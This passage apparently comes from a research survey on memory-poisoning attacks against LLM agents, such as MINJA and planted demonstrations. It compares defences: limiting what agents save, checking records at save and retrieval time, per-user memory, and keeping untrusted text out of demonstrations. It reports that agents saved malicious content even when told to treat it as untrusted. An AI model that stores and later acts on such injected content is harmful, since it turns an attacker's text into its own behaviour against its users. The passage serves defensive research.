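There is more evidence for limiting what an agent saves. OpenClaw, which saves less than Hermes, stored 31.7% of the fake successes, while Hermes stored 73.3%. Both agents used the same model, though they differ in more than how much they save. Defences also need to check content when the agent saves it. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), agents saved a malicious document's content in all 2,520 attack runs, because the filters on fetched documents let it through and none of the defences checked what the agent was about to save. Torres and colleagues combined rules about what to save with a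 second check on each record at retrieval, and report that this sharply reduced their attack's success while the assistants remained useful.

Giving each user a separate memory would stop the basic form of MINJA. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but hijacking an account is much harder than opening one.

The most direct protection against planted examples is to keep untrusted text out of the part of the prompt that holds demonstrations. An operator could fill that part only with examples its staff have checked, and present everything else as reference material. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* offers some indirect support for this approach by distinguishing behaviour to continue from evidence to consult. But labelling material as untrusted is not enough, because in many of Dash and colleagues' tests the prompt told the agents to treat the material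 that way and they still saved some of it to memory. It could then return in a later session as the agent's own experience. A strict separation would therefore have to cover memory too, and an agent that may use only approved examples loses much of the benefit of learning from its own work.
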